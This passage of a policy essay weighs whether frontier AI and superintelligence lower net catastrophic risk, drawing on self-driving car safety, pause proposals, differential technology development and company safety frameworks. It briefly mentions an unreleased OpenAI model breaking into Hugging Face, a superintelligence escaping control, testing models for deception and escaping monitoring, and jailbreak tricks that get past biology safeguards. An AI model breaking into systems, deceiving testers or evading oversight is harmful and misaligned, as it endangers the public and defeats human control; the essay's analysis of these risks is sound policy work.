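If the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, so advancing faster does no extra harm. The authors explain why the risk might fall by returning to Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies should spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later decline, in what economists call a Kuznets curve. In this version the danger comes from technology instead of consumption, and they believe this answers Thorstad's criticism.

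One limit of the argument that matters for AI is its assumption that dangerous and protective technologies all speed up together. The paper gives a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and long-term survival goes from possible to impossible. Speeding up AI while safety research and government keep their old pace would be the same kind of uneven acceleration.

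The argument also concerns state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. If creating superintelligence carries a 10% risk whatever the date, creating it sooner doesn't change that risk. A newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), adds that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. For example, if doubling the pace halves the time but triples the yearly danger, the total danger rises by half. The safest rate of growth is then limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprints, that rate "may easily be high."

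Another objection is that the paper treats safety policy as a single choice by all of humanity, as Carl Shulman complains in a comment on the 2020 version, reproduced on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Companies and governments in a race don't choose that way, and the paper itself makes an exception for extreme policy failures. It is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little support to hurrying one dangerous technology by a few years.

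### The price of one year

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths from the day it launched. A one-year delay would then be expected to save more of the people alive today than it loses only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

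(Strictly, the figure is 0.75 multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds, because a launch that fails would not have saved anyone. If the later launch has a 10% chance of failure, the delay has to remove about 0.68 points.)

Immediate prevention is unrealistic, since new treatments need trials and factories. But slow medicine changes the figure less than it seems to. If the cures arrive ten years after launch, a year's delay moves them from year ten to year eleven, and the people who die in that extra year are still lost. The price falls for other reasons:

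- If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay has to remove about 0.38 points.
- If ordinary research would have prevented a third of the deaths by then anyway, the figure is 0.5 points.
- If governments used the year to prepare trials and factories, so that the cures came only six months later, it is again about 0.38.
- If AI gave each person it saved ten more years instead of reversing ageing, the figure would be about 0.19 points, because universal death costs people an average of 40 years each.

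Combining the second and third of these gives 0.25 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. If only humanity's survival matters, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by more than the background hazard, about 0.09 points on Ord's figures. If McAleese is right in guessing that a year of research removes one percentage point, the delay is justified under all these assumptions.

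### When one failure could be final

The case for releasing cars early would fail if early release carried even a small chance of an irreversible disaster. In RAND's example, early release saves 520,000 more lives by 2070. The United States has about 340 million people, so a 0.15% chance that early release would kill all of them would cancel that gain. Nobody expects cars to cause such a disaster, and RAND's model rightly leaves it out.

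The assumption that the technology is safer from the first day does not hold for superintelligence if its launch carries anything like a 10% risk of death, about thirteen times the share of people who die in a year. Superintelligence would reduce deaths only after the launch, if it works.

Slow adoption doesn't limit the damage from a superintelligence either. When a new car model has a fault, only a small share of traffic is affected, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could endanger people who had never used it. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of improvements and releases rather than a single launch. The more gradual this process is, the more it resembles the rollout of self-driving cars, provided that the early failures are small enough to survive.

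The argument for learning after release weakens most when applied to frontier AI. A car company can study a crash and correct the software, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Developers can learn valuable lessons from the failures of weaker systems, but these help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways. RAND's warning that large improvements in self-driving cars may be hard to achieve before deployment would be alarming if it applied to frontier AI, because at the last and most dangerous step developers would have to make those improvements before deployment.

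The harm of delay does apply to frontier AI models as well as self-driving cars. The deaths of people waiting for a cure matter as much as the deaths of people waiting for a safer car, and a policy of waiting for certainty would ignore both.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026, Amodei called for slower development and asked for "an extra year or two". Suppose that the risk from superintelligence is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Two more years would reduce it to 8.1%, a gain of 1.9 points. For people alive today, this outweighs the loss from waiting, which is about 1.4 points even if AI would prevent nearly all deaths immediately. If the risk starts at 5%, the gain is just under one point and the delay does them more harm than good. The delay helps them only if the starting risk is above about 7%, or about 21% with Bostrom's higher death rate. For humanity's survival, the loss from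 waiting two years is only about 0.2 points, so the delay is worthwhile in all these cases.

So a delay of this length is a modest request. To reject it on these grounds, a person has to believe either that the risk is already small or that safety research achieves little.

In a 2025 book that Bostrom discusses, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global ban with no end date, because they regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence now. In Bostrom's basic model, a permanent ban is best only if the risk of doom is above 97% and research can't reduce it. But if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 35 years. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how large the risk is. People who give weight to future generations would wait even longer.

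A delay improves safety only if useful work happens during it. In Bostrom's scenario, a year of research at 5% progress before the system exists lowers a 20% risk by one point, while the first 1.3 years after it exists lower the risk by nearly ten points. If he is right that progress speeds up this much, Amodei's year or two of delay should come mostly after the system is built. A developer would also find it hardest to stop then, with a finished system and rivals close behind.

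One company can't provide the time by pausing alone. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only months apart, so a leader that paused would soon fall behind. A pause of a year or two would need an agreement, and he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended. In either case, people would be harmed by the delay, and the risk might not fall.

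A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom points out that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer. A fixed end date would help, along with a rule that each further year requires new evidence that the risk is still falling fast enough to justify the wait.

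## Could the protection be had without the most dangerous systems?

The case against waiting for superintelligence assumes that people would have to do without its protection in the meantime. Safer technology might supply some of that protection. If so, comparing a world with superintelligence to today's world overstates the benefits of superintelligence, because people could have had some of them without it.

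Koopman and Widen describe the same mistake with cars as a risk subsidy, in which automatic emergency braking can hide the harm done by a bad computer driver.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Car | Injury crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Today's average car, human driver | 100 |
| Automatic brakes, human driver | 75 |
| Automatic brakes, computer driver | 90 |

Over a billion miles, the computer-driven cars have 900 injury crashes. Today's cars have 1,000, and human drivers with the same brakes as the computer-driven cars would have 750. The computer therefore adds 150 crashes, but a comparison with today's cars alone would show a reduction of 100.

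Cars with an automation feature may be safer than average even if the feature itself increases crashes. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, who estimated that early users of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. Their cars were still much safer than the average American car. Waymo's advantage probably doesn't come mainly from using newer cars, since the insurance study found almost as large an advantage over recent cars as over cars in general.

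The best alternative is the right baseline only when it is available. A regulator who can require automatic brakes should compare the computer-driven car with a car that has them, which gives a baseline of 75. A buyer who can choose only between an old car and a computer-driven one should use the old car's 100. Someone predicting the effect of the new cars should use what carmakers would otherwise sell. If there is a 40% chance that they would fit the brakes without the computer, the expected baseline is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the computer-driven car offers no expected improvement.

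### A smaller break-even

The same correction lowers the transition risk that superintelligence could justify. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a risk of 8% this century, and that superintelligence, together with every other precaution, would cut it to 2.4%. Measured against the 8%, the break-even transition risk is about 5.7%. Now suppose that air filters, stockpiles, specialised software and older models could cut the 8% to 4.8% by themselves. Superintelligence then deserves credit only for the step from 4.8% to 2.4%, and the break-even p comes from

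1 − p = (1 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.024)

which gives about 2.5%. (This leaves out any risk that the alternatives add, and some of them do add risk.)

The alternatives are better for some dangers than for others. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody has tested most of these uses side by side.

| Protective use | Best alternative to releasing the newest general model | What the newest model might add |
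|---|---|---|
| Slowing an airborne epidemic | Air filtration, ultraviolet lamps, masks | Little |
| Vaccinating against a known pathogen | Stockpiles | Better vaccines |
| Designing a vaccine against a new pathogen | Scientists using specialised biology models | Perhaps a lot, by planning and interpreting experiments |
| Screening orders for synthetic genes | A legal requirement and specialised software | Little |
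| Finding and repairing software flaws | Older models, or the newest one for vetted defenders only | Flaws that older models miss |
| Deflecting asteroids | Telescopes and spacecraft | Very little |
| Negotiating and checking treaties | Human experts with older models | Unclear, possibly a lot |
| Noticing dangers nobody has thought of | Human researchers | Possibly a lot, but without evidence so far |

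In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines an epidemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people then put on a mask, and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months. The only AI people use in the story is a personal assistant that runs on their own devices and picks restaurants with clean air.

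Such measures reduce the credit due to a frontier model. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.4 others. If filtration prevents 40% of those infections, and masks and staying at home prevent 40% of the rest, each person infects about 0.86 others and the outbreak dies out. An AI that designed a vaccine in record time would then save few additional lives, though it might have saved millions without the filters and masks. Because the benefits of the AI and the other measures overlap, an analyst can't estimate them separately and add them up.

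Stockpiles are more limited because they work only against pathogens that somebody expected. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but none of it would help against a new coronavirus.

Gene screening is a good example of protection provided by specialised software. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used protein-design programs, not a frontier model, to disguise the genetic sequences of toxins. Many of the disguised sequences got past the screening tools that gene suppliers use. The makers of those tools fixed them, also without a frontier model, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to produce working toxins.

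The same episode shows that a specialised model can be dangerous too. In February 2025 the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of human language. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Later that year researchers used Evo models to design entire genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. So a specialised biology model needs its own estimate of added risk. That risk is easier to estimate than a frontier model's, because the specialised model can't also hack a power company or talk a novice through laboratory work.

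Using older general models is a compromise between safety and usefulness. In the laboratory trial with beginners, mid-2025 models gave at most modest help, which suggests that they are less dangerous than people feared but also less useful to a scientist who needs results quickly. Older models have been more useful for software security. The systems that found and repaired flaws in DARPA's contest combined conventional testing tools with language models that companies were already selling. Models released since then should be credited only with finding flaws those systems would miss, or with finding the same ones more cheaply.

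### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named the policy of advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones "differential technological development". He thought that someone would evade a ban on any technology with large commercial potential, and that with self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology arrives. In biology, for example, he wanted them to speed up work on vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

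He also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoweapons and the defences against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, and wonders whether opinion changed because people's worries shifted from nanotechnology to AI. Yet he has gradually come to find it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence for defence. Supporters of differential development can therefore disagree about whether to build the most capable models.

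Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the policy more precise by distinguishing three types of protective technology. The examples here are mostly from a chapter by one of the paper's authors, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons stop anyone from using them without a code.
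- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology alone and reduce the harm it does. A universal vaccine would protect people from an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

In the accounting identity, safety technologies lower A, defensive technologies add to P, and substitutes add to S. Sandbrink and colleagues recommend considering all the technologies that affect a given risk, then delaying some and advancing others. They present this as one way to generate policy options, which still need broader scrutiny. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed version, concludes that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing.

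Sandberg says this is likely to work when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can check that it does. His clearest example is encryption that quantum computers can't break, which engineers are trying to install before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes. He thinks the approach suits general-purpose technologies badly, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a funder can be much more confident that an air filter will protect people than that a new chatbot will.

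Buterin calls his own version "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence, but only those that don't give more power to a central authority. He distrusts central authorities because they can cause disasters themselves, and notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic.

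Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for defences to be ready, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. He found this the most compelling objection to his earlier writing. His first answer is legal liability. This would include liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

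*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends speeding up three groups of protective AI applications: tools that help people foresee problems, such as AI forecasters; tools that help them cooperate, such as automated negotiators and treaty inspectors; and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as systems that monitor for pandemic pathogens. Funders could collect training data, design tests, and persuade AI companies to set aside computing power. Speeding up a protective capability by a few months could be enough to bring it into use before the dangerous one it guards against. Forethought thinks that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work.

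Most of Buterin's pandemic defences would work even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, whereas Forethought expects broad AI progress to drive many of the applications on its list and tries to steer the results. Some of the largest benefits on that list come from automating AI safety research and protecting powerful models against theft. Neither counts as protection, because both reduce a danger that AI creates.

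The sources disagree most sharply about surveillance. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless somebody finds a much better design, and Buterin considers centralised control itself a danger. Forethought hopes that AI could detect weapons-building without exposing people's private lives, but warns that coordination tools could help a small group hold power over everyone else.

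Differential development could also resolve the dilemma over timing. McAleese points out that slowing all the dangerous technologies together would give researchers more time to make AI safe without leaving humanity exposed to the others. In the earlier example, humanity's chance of survival was 90% if superintelligence came first and 83% if it came last. Suppose other precautions halved the 8% risk from other technologies, and researchers used the extra time to halve the 10% risk from AI. The chance of survival would then be about 91% (0.96 × 0.95) even if superintelligence came last. McAleese concedes that the necessary coordination may be difficult.

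### When the alternative needs a frontier model

One reply is that specialised tools often come from general models, as the language models in DARPA's contest did. Without the general models of 2025, those systems would not have existed. Those general models therefore deserve some credit, but the next model deserves credit only for how much it improves the tools. The dependence also varies, since AlphaFold and Evo 2 were not developed from chatbots.

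A company could also train a powerful general model and use it only to produce a safer, narrower one. This would avoid most of the risk of releasing the general model, but not the risk of an accident while building it. The protection would then be a reason to train the general model, but not to sell access to it.

Another reply is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Take the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that an older model finds 30% of them and a newer one 50%:

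| Who has the newer model | Flaws an attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 21 |
| Both sides | 25 |
| Defenders only | 15 |
| Attackers only | 35 |

The percentages here are invented. If attackers already have an equally good model from somewhere else, giving the newer one to defenders reduces the share of usable flaws from 35 to 25 percent, and the developer deserves credit for the difference. But if attackers have it only because the developer released it to everyone, the 25 percent should be compared with 21 percent, so the release has made things slightly worse. On these numbers, the best policy is to give the model only to defenders.

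Google has tried something close to this. In July 2025, it announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google fixed the flaw without releasing Big Sleep to the public.

Restricting access doesn't remove every danger. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so limiting who could use it didn't prevent the attack. Restricting access also lets the developer decide whose systems are worth defending, the kind of central control Buterin wants to avoid.

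Defenders have less need to keep up with attackers in biology than in software security. An air filter removes a virus from a room no matter how clever the virus's designer was. Vaccine design is closer to software security, because a faster attacker leaves the defender less time.

The strongest argument for frontier models is that only general systems may be able to solve some problems. Ord estimates that unforeseen dangers of human origin make up more than a third of the risk from everything except AI, and nobody can build a specialised tool against a danger that nobody has thought of. Preventing a war may also take combined knowledge of weapons, economics, history and the people in charge. A frontier model that could do these things would deserve a lot of credit because the alternatives are poor, but these uses have the least evidence behind them. Sandberg adds that some dangers may be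 too hard even for a superintelligence to deal with, and that its existence might create new ones.

### Whether anyone would choose the alternative

A safer path is of little use if nobody will take it. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. A 1995 treaty banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. The American government's attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed because code is easy to copy.

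Frontier AI has something in common with both cases. Training a model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could find. But almost every government and large company wants the results, no single authority is in charge, and once a developer has published a model's weights, they are as easy to copy as encryption code. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans that some people would evade, and compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. That is a fair point about dangers that grow with the number of people who have the technology, but it is less reassuring if a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

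Building the defences, the other half of the policy, needs much less agreement. Sandberg observes that one willing funder can make a useful project happen, just as one reckless group can make a harmful one happen. A city can filter the air in its schools whether or not anyone else does. Forethought makes the same argument for protective AI tools.

The baseline should therefore include defences that the decision-maker could provide alone. A government that could buy air filters but chooses not to can't fairly count the resulting infections as a reason to build superintelligence. Similarly, a carmaker that sells automatic brakes only with its self-driving system can't fairly credit that system with the crashes the brakes prevent. No single government or company can bring about a worldwide slowdown, however, so each should discount that option by the chance that it fails.

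An outside observer has to discount every alternative in this way. In the earlier example, other precautions could cut the risk from 8% to 4.8%. If there is only an even chance that governments and companies will take them, the expected risk without superintelligence is 6.4%. The break-even transition risk is then about 4.1%, compared with 5.7% under today's precautions and 2.5% if the better ones were certain.

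## What would a net-risk case for a frontier model have to show?

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry wrote rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, which Koopman and Widen quote, regulators may license an automated car only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under the third, the public can accept the remaining risks if no technology could remove them. The commission treated the reduction in harm as a minimum because its long-term goal was to prevent all harm to people.

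To meet the German rule, a carmaker needs believable crash rates for its cars and for human drivers. A developer who says a frontier model makes the world safer would need much more evidence.

### Is a lower total enough?

Koopman and Widen accept the rule but think a car could satisfy it and still be unacceptable, partly because harm may move from one group to another, as with the imagined fleet whose only victims were children near school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer people in cars but 100 more pedestrians. A European Commission report that they cite recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if the total falls.

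Another reason is negligence. Suppose pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way would probably be liable, and forty years of careful driving would not be a defence. Koopman and Widen want courts to hold the computer driver to the same standard and the manufacturer responsible for meeting it. American regulators already consider more than the total number of deaths. They usually order recalls over a specific dangerous behaviour, as when Tesla had to recall cars that did not come to a full stop at stop signs.

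There is still a good case for relying on the net figure. The 900 people in Goodall's example matter as much as the 100 pedestrians, though nobody will ever know their names. Human driving also spreads its harm unfairly, so keeping it is not a neutral choice. If critics may divide the victims into as many groups as they like, almost any car will fail. Even a car exactly as safe as a human driver for each of twenty separate groups would look worse for at least one of them about 64% of the time by chance, if each group is tested at the usual 5% error rate.

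For cars, the two views rarely conflict. Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than its benchmark predicts, and a company can usually correct a fault such as rolling through stop signs without taking its cars off the road. The conflict is harder to avoid with frontier models. If a model speeds up vaccine development and also helps someone release a virus, the people it saves and the people it kills may live on different continents, and updating the model won't undo the epidemic.

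### How benefits count now

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the part of the EU's AI Act on managing risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It requires measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of how severe and probable they are. For a separate class of "high-risk" systems, the Act will require that the remaining risk be judged acceptable. Neither passage mentions benefits. A regulator might consider them when deciding what is "proportionate" or "acceptable", but the German rule goes much further by making a net reduction in harm a condition of the licence.

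The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's Code of Practice, described earlier, compares only risks, so a developer can't qualify by promising that its model will prevent a pandemic.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, has a section on assessing benefits. Meta calls this an imperfect science, since a discovery's value is hard to measure and may appear long after the model's release. It still says it will consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy a model, while keeping risk at "an appropriate level", for which it gives no figure.

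This doesn't mean a large enough benefit excuses a catastrophic risk. If a model could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, Meta may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Benefits can influence which safeguards Meta chooses, because it wants to reduce the danger while keeping the model useful.

In the earlier version, Meta (2025), the company promised to weigh risks and benefits for any model below its "critical" level, and to stop developing a critical model if it could not reduce the risk. Meta has since softened the labels, changing "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". But the safeguards now apply at a lower level of danger. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plot, whereas now a substantial contribution to one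 can be enough.

Meta's framework sets strict conditions for counting a catastrophe but no comparable conditions for counting a benefit. The catastrophe must have a causal path that the company can identify and simulate, it must be impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be immediate or beyond repair. The assessment may therefore leave out a disaster because Meta can't explain how it would happen, but can still include the hope of curing disease without an explanation of how AI would do it.

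The framework also contains two baselines. The test for whether a harm is new uses a world without general-purpose AI as its baseline. But Meta defines an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people do something, as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. This second baseline changes with each release.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on rivals' models, discussed earlier, mostly compare one company's risk with another's, though Anthropic must also describe any benefits. In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer complained in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic had not made a principled case that its work reduced risk on balance. They wrote that such a case would compare a numerical estimate of the risk the company causes with the risk it removes, and that they knew of no published analysis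 that did so. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy they reviewed.

### When to weigh the benefits

Most developers add safeguards when a model's capabilities reach certain limits. Koessler and colleagues would base those limits on risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation regulators use such a threshold: a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

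Benefits should influence where a risk threshold is set, since it can be sensible to allow more risk from a more useful technology. Koessler and colleagues note that official guidance often tells people to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. They think this guidance is about applying the threshold, and that whoever sets it should always consider benefits. The threshold should be set before a company spends heavily on a model, because afterwards the company has a strong incentive to find that the benefits justify the risk.

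They allow an exception, though, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. For now, they want thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them, so a company might keep a limit that looks too loose because the capability in question brings substantial benefits. That is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it lets the company weigh the benefits again when it is most tempted to exaggerate them.

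It is also hard to say how much risk a given benefit should justify. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI offers, such as basic scientific discoveries. It would also miss protection entirely, since preventing a pandemic, for example, brings in no revenue.

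Some regulators also set stricter limits on expected deaths from larger accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear regulator's formula, an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. The second accident kills a hundred times as many people but has to be ten thousand times less likely. Suppose a model saved 2,000 patients a year but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. On average, it would save 1,000 more people a year than it killed, but its risk would still be far above the limit under a rule like this.

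### What a claim of protection needs

A developer who wants credit for protection should be able to supply seven facts:

1. The danger, defined precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened.
2. The probability of that danger over a stated period if nobody releases the model.
3. The mechanism, from what the model does to the harm that doesn't occur, including everything people have to do in between.
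4. The share of the reduction that is due to this model. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and Koessler and colleagues suggest the same test for harm from AI. It works for benefits too, so the model gets no credit for deaths that other tools would have prevented.
5. The dates when the protection starts and ends. A model's own contribution lasts only until another model would have done the same job, which may be a matter of months.
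6. Any increase that the model causes in the same danger, in percentage points. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, as Koessler and colleagues point out.
7. The probability that the model itself is safe, since the protection depends on it, as in the break-even formula.

The developer also has to measure harm and benefit in the same way. Meta looks for the upper bound of a model's risk, with safeguards off and the best available tools attached, and then places the model in one of three bands. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but it can't be used to calculate net risk, because the bands aren't numerical and subtracting an average benefit from a worst-case harm would not give the net risk anyway. Comparing an average harm with a best-case benefit would be worse, and a company could easily make that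 mistake in its publicity.

### "This model will lower pandemic risk"

No current model comes close to having all seven facts for this claim.

| Fact needed | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Pandemics can start naturally, by accident or on purpose | Which of these the claim covers, and whether it means fewer outbreaks or fewer deaths |
| Baseline probability | At least four flu pandemics and Covid since 1918, or about one every twenty years | The chance of a much worse pandemic, or of a deliberate one |
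| Mechanism | AI can speed up some steps of vaccine research | Whether trials, factories and clinics would keep pace |
| Share due to this model | Filters, stockpiles and specialised biology software already help | How much the newest general model adds to them |
| Dates | A model can help scientists as soon as they have access | When a vaccine that depended on it would reach people |
| Increase in the same danger | Mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most in a laboratory trial, though it could not rule out more | How much a current model helps a skilled attacker, and how often its safeguards fail |
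| Safety of the model | Developers test for deception and for attempts to escape monitoring | Whether a model that behaves well in tests also does so in use |

An ambiguous entry in the first row makes all the others unreliable. If "pandemic risk" means ordinary flu pandemics, the developer has a usable baseline and a fairly believable mechanism. If it means an engineered plague that could threaten humanity, the baseline is a forecast, and the experts who supplied it thought AI might multiply the danger several times. A developer could combine the mechanism from the first meaning with the stakes of the second and make a claim that is true of neither.

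The sixth row depends heavily on safeguards. In Meta's example of an acceptable standard, a model must refuse or safely answer dangerous biology questions at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions that use these tricks and still meet this part of the standard. Meta says it may demand more of a more capable model, and an unsafe answer does not necessarily lead to an epidemic. But anyone estimating the net effect on pandemics would need to know how much those answers would help an attacker.

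Suppose the danger is an outbreak that kills more than a million people, with a baseline chance of 2% a year (all numbers here are invented). A new model speeds up vaccines enough to stop a tenth of such outbreaks from growing that large, which removes 0.2 percentage points. Other tools would have achieved three-quarters of that reduction without the model, so only 0.05 points are due to the model. The model also raises the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak of the same size from 0.1% to 0.2%.

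0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05 percentage points

The developer could truthfully say that its model helps to prevent one large outbreak in ten, even if the model made such outbreaks more likely overall. If safeguards stopped four-fifths of the added attacks, those attacks would raise the risk by only 0.02 points, and the model would lower the overall risk by 0.03 points. In this example, better safeguards determine whether the model raises or lowers the risk. Without them, even a vaccine programme twice as effective would only offset the risk from the added attacks.

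A positive result would still cover only pandemics. A model could lower pandemic risk by 0.03 points a year but raise the risk of a disastrous cyberattack by more.

### Who should have to prove it?

Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish the total risk it expects to cause, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk it is willing to accept. A developer that justifies its work by its benefits should also publish how likely and how large those benefits are. Rough guesses would be enough, even for dangers nobody has thought of, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

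The strongest reason for this position is that the developer earns money from the model while people who never agreed to the risk share the consequences. The developer also knows the model best. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing numbers because honest ones would frighten investors and politicians. They can't prove this, but companies clearly have that incentive, and it applies to claims of benefit as much as to claims of safety.

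The opposite view is that whoever wants to stop a technology should show that it does harm. Koessler and colleagues report a common objection to risk thresholds, that general-purpose AI resembles electricity. Both have countless uses, nobody can foresee all their effects, and preventing every bad one isn't the supplier's job. A power company in 1890 could not have proved that electricity would save more people than it killed. Delay also harms outsiders who are waiting for a treatment. And regulators are biased toward caution, because voters will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a cure that came late.

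Koopman and Widen explain that American carmakers certify their own vehicles without official approval, so the regulator has to find dangerous defects after the cars are sold. In Europe, independent testers examine a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The American system relies on learning from early crashes, so it would be a poor way to regulate a danger that might kill millions the first time it occurs.

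The burden of proof should depend on what the developer is asking for. If its model stays below a preset risk limit, the developer shouldn't have to prove that the model prevents pandemics, just as makers of other software don't. But a developer that wants permission to exceed the limit on the grounds that its model will protect people is asking them to accept one danger in order to reduce another. It should have to supply the seven facts, and if it can't, it should stay within the limit.

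How much proof regulators require matters as much as who has to provide it. Collman and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and they don't expect engineers to produce adequate safeguards against one. If regulators demanded near-certainty, the rule would amount to a ban, because no developer could meet it. There may be good arguments for banning the most dangerous systems, but supporters of a ban should make them openly. A fairer standard for a net-risk claim would be that independent assessors, given the developer's evidence, expect the model to lower total risk even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

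Assessors need protection from the same incentives. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, such as obtaining the pathogen, growing it and releasing it, and asking different people to estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the final answer. Regulators could divide the assessment of a promised vaccine in the same way, with one group judging the design, another the trials and a third the factories.

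The developer also cannot supply all the evidence by itself. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who is trying to build a biological weapon and how far they have got. For the pandemic claim, a government would have to provide much of the baseline, and the company would have to show how much its model raises and lowers the risk.
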